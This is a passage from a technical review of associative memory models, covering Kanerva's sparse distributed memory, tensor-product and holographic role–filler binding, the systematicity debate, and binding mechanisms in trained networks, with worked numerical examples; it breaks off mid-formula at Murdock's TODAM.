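Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to patterns with continuous values. They found that one step of recall has the same form as attention, the operation that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention takes the dot product of a vector called a query with each of a set of vectors called keys. It then takes the exponential of each dot product, divides by the total so that the results add up to 1,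 and uses them as weights to average another set of vectors, called values. In the associative memory, the query is the cue, and the stored patterns serve as both keys and values.

The exponential lets attention pick out one item among many. Suppose queries and keys are random vectors of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and attention divides their dot products by 8, the standard scaling for this length. A key identical to the query has a scaled dot product of 8 and an exponential of about 3,000, while an unrelated key has an average exponential of about 1.6. The matching key therefore receives about half of the total weight even when there are 1,800 unrelated keys. If several keys are similar to the query, however, attention returns an average of their values, much like a mixture state in Hopfield's network. Ramsauer and colleagues found that many attention operations in a trained language model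 compute such averages instead of retrieving a single item.

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory*, asked how a brain might achieve the capacity of a dense associative memory without a separate neuron for each pattern. Such a memory needs connections that each join more than two neurons. They proposed that astrocytes, non-neuronal cells whose branches contact many synapses, could provide these connections. In their model, the number of stored patterns grows faster than in earlier biological versions because the interactions among the astrocytes' branches store part of each memory. The support for this proposal is mathematical and computational, not experimental.

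## Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

The length of the patterns limits how many a Hopfield network can hold. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory avoids this limit with a large extra layer of storage locations that the patterns share. Kanerva presented it in his book *Sparse Distributed Memory* (1988) as a mathematical model of human long-term memory.

The memory uses binary words of about 1,000 bits as both addresses and data. Two random words differ by about 500 bits, and almost every pair differs by 450 to 550. A cue with 100 wrong bits is therefore much closer to the right word than to any other.

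The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses are far too many for each to have its own storage location, so Kanerva gives random addresses to a million locations. "Sparse" refers to these locations, which occupy a tiny fraction of the possible addresses. The stored words are dense, with about half their bits on.

### Writing to many locations and reading by vote

With so few locations, even the one nearest to a given address typically differs from it in about 425 bits. The memory therefore activates every location within 451 bits of the address, about one in a thousand. Each location has a counter for every bit of the data. To write a word, the memory updates the counters at all of the roughly 1,000 active locations, adding 1 where the word has a 1 and subtracting 1 where it has a 0. To read, it sums the active locations' counters for each bit and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive.

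Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues (1988), in *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype*, illustrate the method with addresses from 1 to 1,000 and locations at 5.5, 15.5, 25.5 and so on. Suppose the memory stores 10101010 at address 139 and 11001011 at address 169, and the cue is 150. Each address activates the locations within 25 of it, so the cue shares four locations with the first word and three with the second. The second bit is 0 in the first word and 1 in the second, so its sum is −4 + 3 = −1, which is read as 0. The other bits work the same way, and the memory returns 10101010, the word whose address is closer to the cue. If each word were stored only at the location nearest its address, the location nearest the cue would be empty.

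A read is therefore a vote among all the stored words, each weighted by the number of locations its address shares with the cue. In the full-sized memory, this number falls quickly with distance. Jaeckel (1989), in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory*, gives Kanerva's figures: an address shares about 1,000 locations with itself, 267 with an address 100 bits away, and only one with an unrelated address 500 bits away.

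### A noisy read, step by step

Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random words, each stored with the word itself as the address, and the cue is one of those words with 100 bits wrong. The cue activates about 267 of the locations where that word was stored, so the signal at each bit is about 267.

Each of the other 9,999 words shares n locations with the cue and adds either n or −n to the sum, where n follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. These contributions average zero, so the variance of each is the average of n², which is 2. The number of copies of the right word also varies, which adds 267 to the variance of the sum. The crosstalk therefore has a standard deviation of √(267 + 2 × 9,999), or about 142.

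The signal is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so about 3 percent of the bits come out wrong. One read reduces the number of wrong bits from 100 to about 30. If the memory uses this output as the next cue, the new cue shares about 557 locations with the right word. The signal is then 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and the expected number of wrong bits is 0.05.

Repeated reading works only if the first cue is close enough to the stored word. A cue with 200 wrong bits shares 97 locations with the right word and produces an output with about 250 wrong bits. Further reads add errors until the output is unrelated to the word. The critical distance separates cues that lead to the right word from cues that lead away from it. At this distance, a read leaves the number of wrong bits unchanged. The critical distance shrinks as the memory fills. The estimates in the table use the same formula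 and interpolate between Kanerva's figures for shared locations.

| Words stored | Critical distance |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 165 bits |
| 20,000 | about 105 bits |
| 30,000 | about 70 bits |
| 40,000 | about 40 bits |

When the memory holds around 50,000 words, even a perfect cue begins to drift away from the stored word. Jaeckel reports that Kanerva, under similar assumptions, put the maximum distance from which a word can be recovered at about 200 bits. The formula used here gives a critical distance that large only if the memory holds no more than about 6,600 words.

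In *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, Kanerva (1992) shows that the vote can also extract a pattern the memory never stored. He took a 256-bit picture of a circle, made nine copies with 20 percent noise, and stored each copy at its own address. Cueing the memory with a tenth noisy copy retrieved a much cleaner circle, and using that circle as the next cue retrieved a nearly perfect one. If all nine copies had equal weight, a majority vote would leave 2 percent of the bits wrong. The memory can also store a sequence by using each word as the address of the next, so a noisy cue from the middle retrieves the rest.

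### Capacity

Let H be the number of locations and a the fraction that each address activates. Dividing the sum by aH, the number of copies of the right word, gives for an exact cue

readout = 1 + crosstalk, where the variance of the crosstalk is P/H + a²P + 1/(aH).

The term P/H is the crosstalk in a Hopfield network with H in place of N. The other two terms depend on the radius. Too large a radius makes unrelated words share too many locations, which increases a²P, while too small a radius leaves each word with few copies, whose number varies more, which increases 1/(aH). The sum of the three terms is smallest when a = (2HP)^(−1/3). For a million locations and 10,000 words, this activates about 370 locations instead of 1,000. A noisy cue needs a somewhat larger radius.

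In a very large memory with the best radius, the error rate depends only on P/H, the ratio of stored words to locations. Kanerva allows one wrong bit in a thousand, which gives a capacity of about 0.105H words. A memory with a million locations can hold 96,000 words, assuming exact cues and a radius chosen for that load. In practice, he recommends storing no more than 1 to 5 percent as many words as there are locations.

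Adding locations therefore raises capacity without lengthening the words. But Keeler (1986), in *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models*, found that the two models store the same number of bits per adjustable connection, so the extra layer raises capacity only by allowing more connections. His comparison leaves out the fixed connections that compare the cue with each location's address. When addresses and data have the same length, there are as many fixed connections as adjustable ones.

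Under Chou's stricter criterion, the memory must, for most sets of random words, return the right word from every address within δN bits of the correct one. The spheres of addresses around different words therefore cannot overlap, so no memory of any design can hold more than about 2^(N(1−h(δ))) words, where h(δ) = −δ·log₂δ − (1−δ)·log₂(1−δ). If up to 10 percent of the address bits can be wrong, this limit is about 2^(0.53N).

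Chou proved that Kanerva's memory can match this rate of growth, but it needs a very large number of locations. For 10 percent errors, his formulas give about 2^(0.77N) locations, so the number of locations per stored word also grows exponentially. He also pointed out that capacity cannot grow in proportion to the number of locations without limit, because there are only 2ᴺ addresses. This corrects Kanerva and Keeler, who had argued that it could, but the correction makes no practical difference with 1,000-bit addresses and a million locations.

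All these results assume random addresses, and the memory does much worse when addresses are similar. Suppose 11 unrelated data words are stored at addresses that all differ from one another by 100 bits. Each pair of words then shares 267 locations instead of one, so a retrieved bit is wrong whenever at least seven of the other ten words have the opposite value at that bit. Even an exact cue retrieves a word with about one bit in six wrong. Kanerva therefore advises choosing the locations' addresses to suit the data.

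### Checking ten bits instead of a thousand

Jaeckel's alternative design changes only the rule for activating locations. A location becomes active if ten address bits, chosen at random for that location, all have the required values. A random address meets this condition for any given location with probability 1/2¹⁰, so it activates about 977 of the million locations.

Jaeckel's simpler rule makes the memory more tolerant of noise. In Kanerva's design, most of the locations within 451 bits of an address lie close to that limit because the space has so many dimensions, so changing a single bit of the address replaces about 11 percent of the active locations. In Jaeckel's design, the change affects only the locations that check that bit, or 1 percent of those active. Two addresses 100 bits apart share 339 active locations in Jaeckel's design, compared with 267 in Kanerva's.

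Jaeckel calculated that if a cue with 100 wrong bits must retrieve each bit with 99 percent accuracy, Kanerva's design can store 6,433 words and his own can store 11,972. With 10,000 stored words, his design also raises the critical distance from about 165 bits to about 190. In a second report (1989), Jaeckel treats the two designs as the ends of a range in which each location checks some number of bits and requires a minimum number of matches.

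### The cerebellum as an associative memory

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 independently proposed that the cortex of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in fine motor control, is an associative memory. Kanerva noticed the resemblance to his own model only after developing it. Kanerva (1993), in *SDM and Related Models*, describes the correspondence using cell counts for a cat.

| Part of the memory | Proposed counterpart | Number in a cat |
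|---|---|---|
| Address bits | Mossy fibres, which bring input from elsewhere in the brain | Several million |
| Locations | Granule cells | Billions |
| Counters | Synapses between granule cells' axons and Purkinje cells | About 100,000 per Purkinje cell |
| Data being written | Climbing fibres, each paired with a Purkinje cell | About a million |
| Output bits | Purkinje cells | About a million |

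The pairing of climbing fibres with Purkinje cells is the most suggestive part of the comparison. To change the right counters, the memory must deliver each data bit to every counter for that bit, and a climbing fibre that reaches a single Purkinje cell could do this.

One discrepancy is that a granule cell receives input from only three to five mossy fibres, so it cannot measure the distance between two long addresses. Another of Jaeckel's designs shows that the memory can work without doing so. If a tenth of the input fibres are active and a location requires activity in three particular fibres, about one location in a thousand becomes active. But if a fifth of the fibres are active, the proportion is eight times higher. In Marr's model, another type of neuron, the Golgi cell, limits this variation by adjusting the granule cells' thresholds. In his example, between 500 and 5,000 of 200,000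 granule cells are active, however many of the 7,000 inputs are on.

The number of connections to each Purkinje cell is a more serious constraint. Kanerva's model connects every location to every output, but a Purkinje cell receives signals from only about 100,000 of the billions of granule cells. By the capacity formula, each Purkinje cell could learn its response to fewer than 9,000 random patterns at an error rate of one in a thousand, regardless of the total number of granule cells.

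Kanerva calls his interpretation of the cerebellum an outline and acknowledges that it leaves out several cell types and the physiology of the synapses. The evidence for it is the cerebellum's wiring and cell counts, which show that the cerebellum could work as a sparse distributed memory but not that it does.

### The connection with attention

Bricken and Pehlevan's *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) relates Kanerva's read operation to attention in transformers. Both compute a weighted combination of stored vectors. The dot product of two length-N words of +1s and −1s is N − 2d, where d is the number of bits that differ, so the exponential weights in attention fall exponentially with distance. The weight in Kanerva's memory is the number of shared locations, so the two operations match if that number also falls exponentially with distance.

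The table compares Kanerva's figures with an exponential curve fitted at 50 and 200 bits.

| Distance in bits | Shared locations | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 739 |
| 50 | 445 | 445 |
| 100 | 267 | 268 |
| 150 | 162 | 161 |
| 200 | 97 | 97 |
| 300 | 30 | 35 |
| 400 | 7 | 13 |
| 500 | 1 | 4.6 |

The exponential curve fits almost perfectly between 50 and 200 bits. It is too low for an exact match and more than four times too high for an unrelated word. The overestimate matters when there are many unrelated words. Among 10,000 of them, an exact match has about 9 percent of the total weight in Kanerva's memory but only 1.6 percent on the exponential curve.

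The match also requires vectors of equal length, because otherwise a long key can attract more attention than a shorter one closer in direction to the query. Finally, the radius must suit the sharpness of attention. A radius of 451 bits corresponds to multiplying the cosine between query and key by about 5 before taking the exponential, and a smaller radius corresponds to a larger multiplier. Bricken and Pehlevan report that trained GPT-2 language models satisfy their conditions.

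Kanerva's memory and a transformer read in corresponding ways but store differently. Kanerva's memory adds all its words into one fixed set of counters, and crosstalk limits how many it can hold. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for each position in the text, so its storage grows with the text. In this respect attention is closer to a local code. The blog post *Sparse Distributed Memory and Hopfield Networks* argues that Kanerva's memory anticipated modern Hopfield networks. That is fair as a description of the weighting, since both favour close matches far more strongly than Hopfield's original rule does.

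Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, applied Kanerva's design to the problem of forgetting in neural networks. Networks that learn several tasks in succession tend to forget the earlier ones, because training on a new task changes connections that the old ones rely on. In Kanerva's memory, two unrelated addresses share only about one of their 1,000 active locations, so storing a new word leaves nearly all the counters for an old one unchanged. Bricken and colleagues built a trainable network on this principle, keeping only the K most strongly activated hidden units on for each input, and found that it learned successive tasks well.

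One difficulty in training such a network is that "dead" units never become active and so never learn. Sparse activity also protects old knowledge only when new inputs differ enough to activate other units. In Kanerva's memory itself, every new word adds a little crosstalk to all the others, and once the memory is overloaded it loses old and new words alike.

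## Binding roles to fillers in a single vector

Kanerva's memory can store any 1,000-bit vector, so it could store a sentence if a single vector could represent one. Adding the patterns for the words does not work, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words and so produce the same sum. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, points out that adding patterns for colours and shapes likewise gives the same result for a red circle with a blue triangle as for a red triangle with a blue circle. This is the binding problem that arose earlier for two dots on a square.

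A representation of a sentence must record which filler occupies which role. In "dog bites man", the filler *dog* occupies the role of agent (the one that bites), and the filler *man* occupies the role of patient (the one bitten). Paul Smolensky responded to a philosophical criticism of neural networks by developing a general way to record such pairings.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, cannot account for a basic feature of thought. Their argument runs as follows:

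1. Understanding is systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Thought is systematic too, because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses.
3. The explanation is that the mental representations of the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part means about the same in both.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. Activity in one node can cause activity in another, but no node is part of another.
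5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

To support the first premise, they compare knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A person can learn any page of a phrase book without learning the rest, but no native speaker knows a language this way. They think animals are systematic too, and bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. Earlier arguments of this kind relied on people's ability, in principle, to understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland did not accept that this ability is essential to human thought, but systematicity does not depend on it.

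Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that distributed representations do not get around the fourth premise. A pattern over many units has many pieces, but the pieces need not represent anything. Even if one of the units for *cup* means "has a handle", that feature belongs to the definition of a cup and is not a part of the representation in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

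They also considered conjunctive units, such as one for John as agent and another for Mary as patient. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same units. More specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need about as many of them as there are sentences. Conjunctive units also would not explain systematicity, because if "John as agent" and "John as patient" are unrelated units, a network could easily have one without the other.

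Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a neural network could implement a system of structured symbols, much as transistors implement a computer program. *Systematicity redux* explains that their challenge to connectionism is therefore a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it explains it by implementing structured symbols, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

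### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents each filler as a pattern over one group of units and each role as a pattern over another. A third group has one binding unit for every pairing of a filler unit with a role unit. To bind a filler to a role, each binding unit multiplies the activities of its filler unit and role unit. The resulting pattern is the tensor product of the filler and role vectors, and the sum of these products over all filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

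In a small example, *dog* is (1, 2), *man* is (3, 1), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). Two filler units and two role units require four binding units. The table leaves out the verb, which would have its own role.

| Pattern | Filler 1 × role 1 | Filler 1 × role 2 | Filler 2 × role 1 | Filler 2 × role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* as agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *man* as patient | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
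| "Dog bites man" (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Man bites dog" | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. The agent of the first can be found by multiplying the binding units' activities by the agent role's values and adding the products for each filler unit, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is *dog*. The same procedure with the patient role gives (3, 1), or *man*.

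This readout is exact because the two role vectors are orthogonal. If the agent role were instead (1, 0) and the patient role (0.6, 0.8), their cosine would be 0.6, and reading out the agent would give *dog* plus 0.6 times *man*. Smolensky shows that a different readout vector can remove this intrusion as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Linear independence requires at least as many role units as roles.

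A network can also use more roles than it has role units, if it tolerates some intrusion. Smolensky calculated how many bindings with random role vectors of equal length it takes before the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler. With 100 role units, his formula gives about 13. He calls this estimate very conservative, because it adds the sizes of the intrusions as if they all pointed the same way. If the fillers are unrelated, the intrusions partly cancel and reach the size of the correct filler only at around 100 bindings.

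The sum of tensor products is also the set of connection weights that a simple associative network would learn by pairing each role pattern with its filler. Smolensky's binding units therefore store as activity what a network like Willshaw's stores as connection weights. Many earlier codes are special cases of this scheme, including the one used in DCPS, the rule-following network described earlier. Smolensky imagines three groups of 2,000 units, one for each letter of a triple. Their full tensor product would need 2,000³, or eight billion, binding units, of which DCPS keeps 2,000.

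The main disadvantage of tensor products is their size. To represent "Mary thinks that dog bites man", the whole pattern for "dog bites man" must become a filler. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple sentence needs 1,000 binding units, a sentence inside a sentence needs 10,000, and a third level needs 100,000. Plate notes that Smolensky suggested limiting the depth of nesting, for example to four levels.

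### Does a tensor product have parts?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had not met the challenge. The parts of a written sentence, or of a conventional computer's symbols, are physically present whenever the whole is, but the parts of a tensor product are not. For example, the four binding units for "dog bites man" have activities of 4, −2, 3 and 1, and the pattern (1, 2) for *dog* does not appear among them. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts that are merely recoverable cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain how thought works.

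The example above suggests this objection is too strong. Reversing the sign of the two binding units that involve role unit 2 turns the pattern for "dog bites man" into the pattern for "man bites dog". The same operation swaps agent and patient for any pair of fillers, without the network having to extract either one. The result therefore depends on the structure of the representation, even though no unit or group of units contains a separate copy of *dog*.

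Their other objection is harder to answer. Systematicity seems to be a law about minds, so an explanation of it should show why a mind could hardly lack it. A designer who uses tensor products gets a systematic network, but could just as easily build one that represents "dog bites man" and not "man bites dog". Nothing about neural networks in general rules this out. Smolensky did not claim otherwise. He offered tensor products as a way to combine the strengths of symbols and networks.

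Several other connectionist models followed, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Some philosophers would count a successful model as a new sort of symbol system, which would put it on the second horn of the dilemma. The disagreement is then largely about what qualifies as a symbol, so experiments on the network could not settle it.

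### From holograms to circular convolution

The tensor product grows because it keeps the product of every filler unit with every role unit. Holographic models of memory combine these products into a smaller number of sums. Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins both published models in 1968 of how memory might retrieve a whole signal from a fragment. Such models rely on convolution, which several models of human memory use to associate pairs of items. But ordinary convolution of two vectors of length N produces one of length 2N − 1, so nested associations still require longer vectors.

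Plate avoided this growth with circular convolution, in which the result wraps around at the ends and keeps the same length. Element j of the convolution of c and x is

tⱼ = sum over i of cᵢ·xⱼ₋ᵢ,

where the subscripts run from 0 to N − 1 and then start again at 0. With three elements, t₀ is c₀x₀ + c₁x₂ + c₂x₁. Each of the nine products in the tensor product of c and x appears in exactly one of the three sums.

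To recover x, the network applies circular correlation, which is the same as convolving the result with a reordered copy of c. The first element of the output is c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂, which works out as

x₀(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)(c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₂c₀).

If the elements of c are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/N, the first bracket is close to 1 when the vector is long. The products in the second bracket average to zero, so the output is a noisy copy of x. The noise in each element has about the same variance as x, so the cosine between the output and x is only about 0.71, even when the vector holds a single pair.

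The noise is tolerable because the output's cosine with an unrelated item is near zero. A separate clean-up memory compares the output with every item in the codebook and returns the closest match. Plate thought Hopfield networks had too little capacity for this. Kanerva's memory had enough but could store only binary vectors, so Plate's simulations instead compared the output with a list of the items.

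Plate tested the scheme with vectors of 512 elements. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" was the sum of a label for eating, the agent role convolved with *Mark*, and the object role convolved with *the fish*. Reading out the agent gave a dot product of 0.62 with *Mark*, 0.47 with *John* and 0.41 with *Paul*. John and Paul scored well because he built the vectors for all three men partly from a shared pattern for *person*. He calculated that, with a randomly chosen set of vectors, the probability of correctly identifying Mark would be at least 0.996, or 0.984 if there were 100 other people to confuse him with. When he read out the object in "John ate", which has none, no item scored above 0.07.

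Similar sentences also have similar vectors, so a network can compare sentences without taking their vectors apart. The vector for "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with the vector for "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with the one for "The fish saw John", even though the last sentence uses the same words as the first.

The vector for a sentence has no more elements than the vector for a word, so it can fill a role in another sentence. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" this way. Because the order of convolution makes no difference, if the same kind of frame appears twice inside another of that kind, the agent of the object has the same code as the object of the agent. Shuffling the elements of the two vectors differently before convolving them makes the two codes different.

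### Binding element by element

A Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a set of waves, and in that form circular convolution multiplies matching elements. The exact inverse divides by each element of the transformed cue, which greatly amplifies noise when an element is small, so Plate usually preferred the approximate inverse. If every element of the transformed cue has a magnitude of 1, the two inverses are the same and unbinding adds no noise of its own.

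Other researchers used element-by-element multiplication. Ross Gayler chose vectors of +1s and −1s, so multiplying twice by the same vector changes nothing. For example, binding the filler (+1, +1, −1, −1) to the role (+1, −1, +1, −1) gives (+1, −1, −1, +1), and multiplying by the role again restores the filler. Kanerva's binary spatter code does the same with 0s and 1s. Gayler later named the whole family vector-symbolic architectures.

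| Scheme | Elements | Binding | Unbinding | Length of a bound pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product (Smolensky) | Any numbers | All pairwise products | Exact if roles are linearly independent | N² |
| Holographic reduced representation (Plate) | Random real numbers | Circular convolution | Approximate | N |
| The same in wave form | Complex numbers of magnitude 1 | Multiply matching elements | Exact | N |
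| Multiply–add–permute (Gayler) | +1 and −1 | Multiply matching elements | Exact, by multiplying again | N |
| Binary spatter code (Kanerva) | 0 and 1 | Exclusive OR of matching bits | Exact, by repeating it | N |

The lengths assume that roles and fillers each have N elements. "Exact" refers to a single pair, since every scheme with bound pairs of length N produces crosstalk when it adds several pairs.

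Exclusive OR gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so Kanerva's binding is the same operation as Gayler's in different notation. When adding pairs, Gayler's scheme can keep the sums as whole numbers, while Kanerva's reduces each sum to a single bit by majority vote. The vote discards information, so a vector that holds many pairs needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many dimensions for the same accuracy.

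### How many pairs fit in one vector?

Suppose an N-dimensional vector is the sum of k role–filler pairs, and unbinding itself adds no noise. Unbinding one role leaves the right filler plus k − 1 patterns that look random. The network compares this result with each of the M fillers in a codebook. The crosstalk in each comparison has a variance of about k/N, as it does for a plain sum of k patterns.

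A wrong filler wins if its readout exceeds that of the right one. The difference between the two readouts has mean 1 and variance 2k/N, so by the normal approximation it falls below zero with a probability of less than e^(−N/(4k)). With M fillers, the chance that any wrong one wins is less than M times this amount. Setting that equal to the tolerated error ε gives

N = 4k·ln(M/ε).

With 10 pairs, 1,000 possible fillers and a 1 percent risk of misidentifying a given filler, the vector needs about 460 dimensions (N). Doubling the number of pairs doubles N, but having ten times as many possible fillers adds only 92 dimensions. Identifying all ten fillers with a total error risk of 1 percent requires about 550 dimensions.

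The formula overestimates the requirement because it counts each wrong filler as a separate source of error. If the right filler happens to have a low readout, many wrong ones exceed it at once, and the formula counts them all. Allowing for this reduces the requirement from 460 to about 330. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) use this more exact calculation in their theory of sequence indexing and working memory. They found that different vector-symbolic schemes perform similarly, and better than earlier analyses had predicted.

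Plate had analyzed a harder task, in which the network has no information about which items are cues, so it must test every possible pair against a threshold without making a mistake. The table compares the requirements for k = 10, M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The last two rows use formulas that Plate fitted to numerical solutions.

| Task | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Find the filler of one known role, by the formula above | 460 |
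| The same, by the more exact calculation | about 330 |
| Find which items are in a plain sum | about 640 |
| Find all the pairs without knowing any cues | about 1,060 |

Much of the gap between 330 and 1,060 therefore comes from the difference in tasks. Circular convolution with ordinary random vectors also adds noise roughly equivalent to three extra pairs, which raises 460 to about 600. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) proved bounds for four vector-symbolic schemes by relating them to Bloom filters and methods of compressing high-dimensional data.

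Using 460 numbers to store ten fillers is inefficient, since the fillers carry only 100 bits, but Plate accepted this. He estimated that three pairs of items from a codebook of 1,024 amount to slightly less than 60 bits and fit comfortably in 512 numbers. One vector can hold several pairs, each encoded as a vector of the same length, because it stores them very inaccurately, with just enough detail to tell their items apart from the rest of the codebook. Plate recommended such vectors for small, coherent structures and thought that a long list belonged in some other kind of memory.

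For nested structures, Plate counts the terms after multiplying out all the brackets, which gives five for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". He found that the required number of dimensions grows almost linearly with this count, assuming the terms have equal weight. In his simulation, however, he divided every three-term frame by √3 to keep its length near 1, so the inner sentence's terms were divided twice. If the nesting continues this way, each further level triples the number of dimensions needed to read out the deepest terms.

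The effect was already visible with two levels. When he read out the agent of the inner sentence directly, *Mark* scored 0.27 and *Paul* 0.23. When he first retrieved the inner sentence and cleaned it up, then read out its agent, the scores returned to 0.62 for *Mark* and 0.47 for *John*. This method is more reliable but slower, and it works only if the clean-up memory already contains the inner sentence.

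### Finding all the factors at once

Unbinding requires a known role or filler, but sometimes none of the factors is known. A scene analyser might represent an object as the product of vectors for its shape, colour and position, and then have to find all three from the product. With 100 candidates for each factor, there are a million combinations to check.

Resonator networks, which Frady, Kent, Olshausen and Sommer introduced in 2020, search these combinations without listing them. For each factor, the network starts with an estimate that blends all the candidates. To improve its estimate of the shape, it multiplies the composite by its current estimates of colour and position. If both estimates are correct, the result is exactly the shape vector. The network compares the result with the 100 shape vectors, adds those vectors together weighted by how well they match, and reduces each element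 of the sum to +1 or −1. It then does the same for colour and position, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

The first guesses contain very little information. A blend of 100 random vectors, reduced to +1s and −1s, has an overlap of only about 0.08 with each of them. Multiplying the composite by two such blends leaves an overlap of about 0.006 with the right shape. Even with 10,000 dimensions, accidental overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the right shape does not stand out. The early steps are close to a random search, but once one guess improves, the others become easier to improve. The network may still fail to find the answer. Frady and colleagues found in simulations that the largest number of combinations it can search reliably grows roughly as the square of N.

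### Can learned conjunctive units do the same job?

In all these schemes, the designer chooses the binding operation. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argued that a network can instead learn conjunctive units, each of which responds to several combinations. They also argued against temporal synchrony, the popular theory that neurons for the features of the same object fire at the same moment.

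Their simplest example has three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each. These six units cannot distinguish a red circle and a green square from a red square and a green circle. Adding one more unit that responds to red circles, green squares and blue triangles resolves this case and every other pair of objects that differ in both colour and shape. The two colours and two shapes in such a pair can be combined in two ways, and exactly one of them activates the extra unit.

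They then trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, such as what was at a given place or where one object was relative to the other. The network had 200 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, and there were 62,400 possible inputs. For familiar objects in object-place combinations it had not been trained on, it was right about 95 percent of the time after training on about a quarter of the inputs, and about 80 percent of the time after training on about a tenth. Errors levelled off at about 15 percent on two objects it had never seen. Some hidden units had learned combinations of object, place and relation, while others responded to a place whatever object was there, or to an object's features wherever it was.

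O'Reilly and Busby emphasize that 200 units encode more than 62,400 inputs, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the input layer's 128 units, eight feature units at each of 16 places, already distinguish every input and bind features to places. The generalization to untrained inputs is better evidence, because it shows that conjunctive units need not be tied to the examples that produced them.

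It is only a partial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The new objects were new combinations of familiar features, the scenes had no nested structure, and a network that is right 85 percent of the time is not systematic in their sense. A learning method that added competition between units and a rule that strengthens connections between active units made roughly half as many errors as another method. O'Reilly and Busby think that the brain also needs attention to select one object at a time, and they do not claim that such units solve every binding problem in the cortex.

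### Looking for binding in trained networks

Plate (1992), in *Holographic Recurrent Networks*, built convolution into networks that generate sequences, and these networks outperformed ordinary recurrent networks. This shows that binding can be useful, but researchers have to examine networks without a built-in binding operation to find out whether networks learn to bind through training.

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky looked for filler and role vectors whose tensor products would add up to the vectors that trained recurrent networks produced for sequences. The approximation worked well for networks trained to reproduce sequences of digits. For four models trained on natural sentences, however, adding roles improved only marginally on a plain sum of word vectors. This may be because the sentence models' training tasks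 didn't require them to track order closely, as reproducing a sequence does.

Large language models use a different method for facts in their input. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt studied how a model given text about a green square and a blue circle represents which colour goes with which shape. They found that the model adds one vector, called a binding ID, to its activity for both "green" and "square", and a different binding ID to its activity for "blue" and "circle". When they changed the binding IDs inside the network, the model paired the items differently.

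This binding is additive. It works, despite the problem shown by the example of the dog and the man, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, so each tag stays with its own item. If the model added all four tagged vectors together, the tags would no longer show which items shared them. Multiplicative binding is necessary only when several pairs must share one vector.

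More recent work suggests tags of this kind are only part of the mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and foods. With short lists, models mostly find the answer by its position in the list. With longer lists, position becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and the models also rely on the content of the paired item and on a direct pointer to the answer. These experiments show how models retrieve pairs from separate positions, but not how much role–filler structure the vector at any one position contains.

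## Models of human memory that match a probe to everything stored

Psychologists used superposed patterns to model human memory well before Plate used them for sentences. Most of these models concern recognition. In a typical experiment, people study a list of about 30 words and then judge whether each test word was on it. A "yes" to a studied word is a hit, and a "yes" to a new word is a false alarm.

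The review *Global matching models of recognition memory* defines global matching models as those that compare the test word, or probe, with each stored memory and combine the similarities into a single number, called familiarity. A person says "yes" if familiarity exceeds a criterion. Psychologists usually measure accuracy by d′, the difference in average familiarity between studied and new words divided by the standard deviation of familiarity, which they estimate from hit and false-alarm rates.

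### One composite or many traces

Some of these models add everything into one composite. Bennet Murdock's TODAM (theory of distributed associative memory, 1982) represents each word as a vector of random numbers and adds up the vectors of the studied words. If word i has vector xᵢ and strength sᵢ, and p is the probe, then

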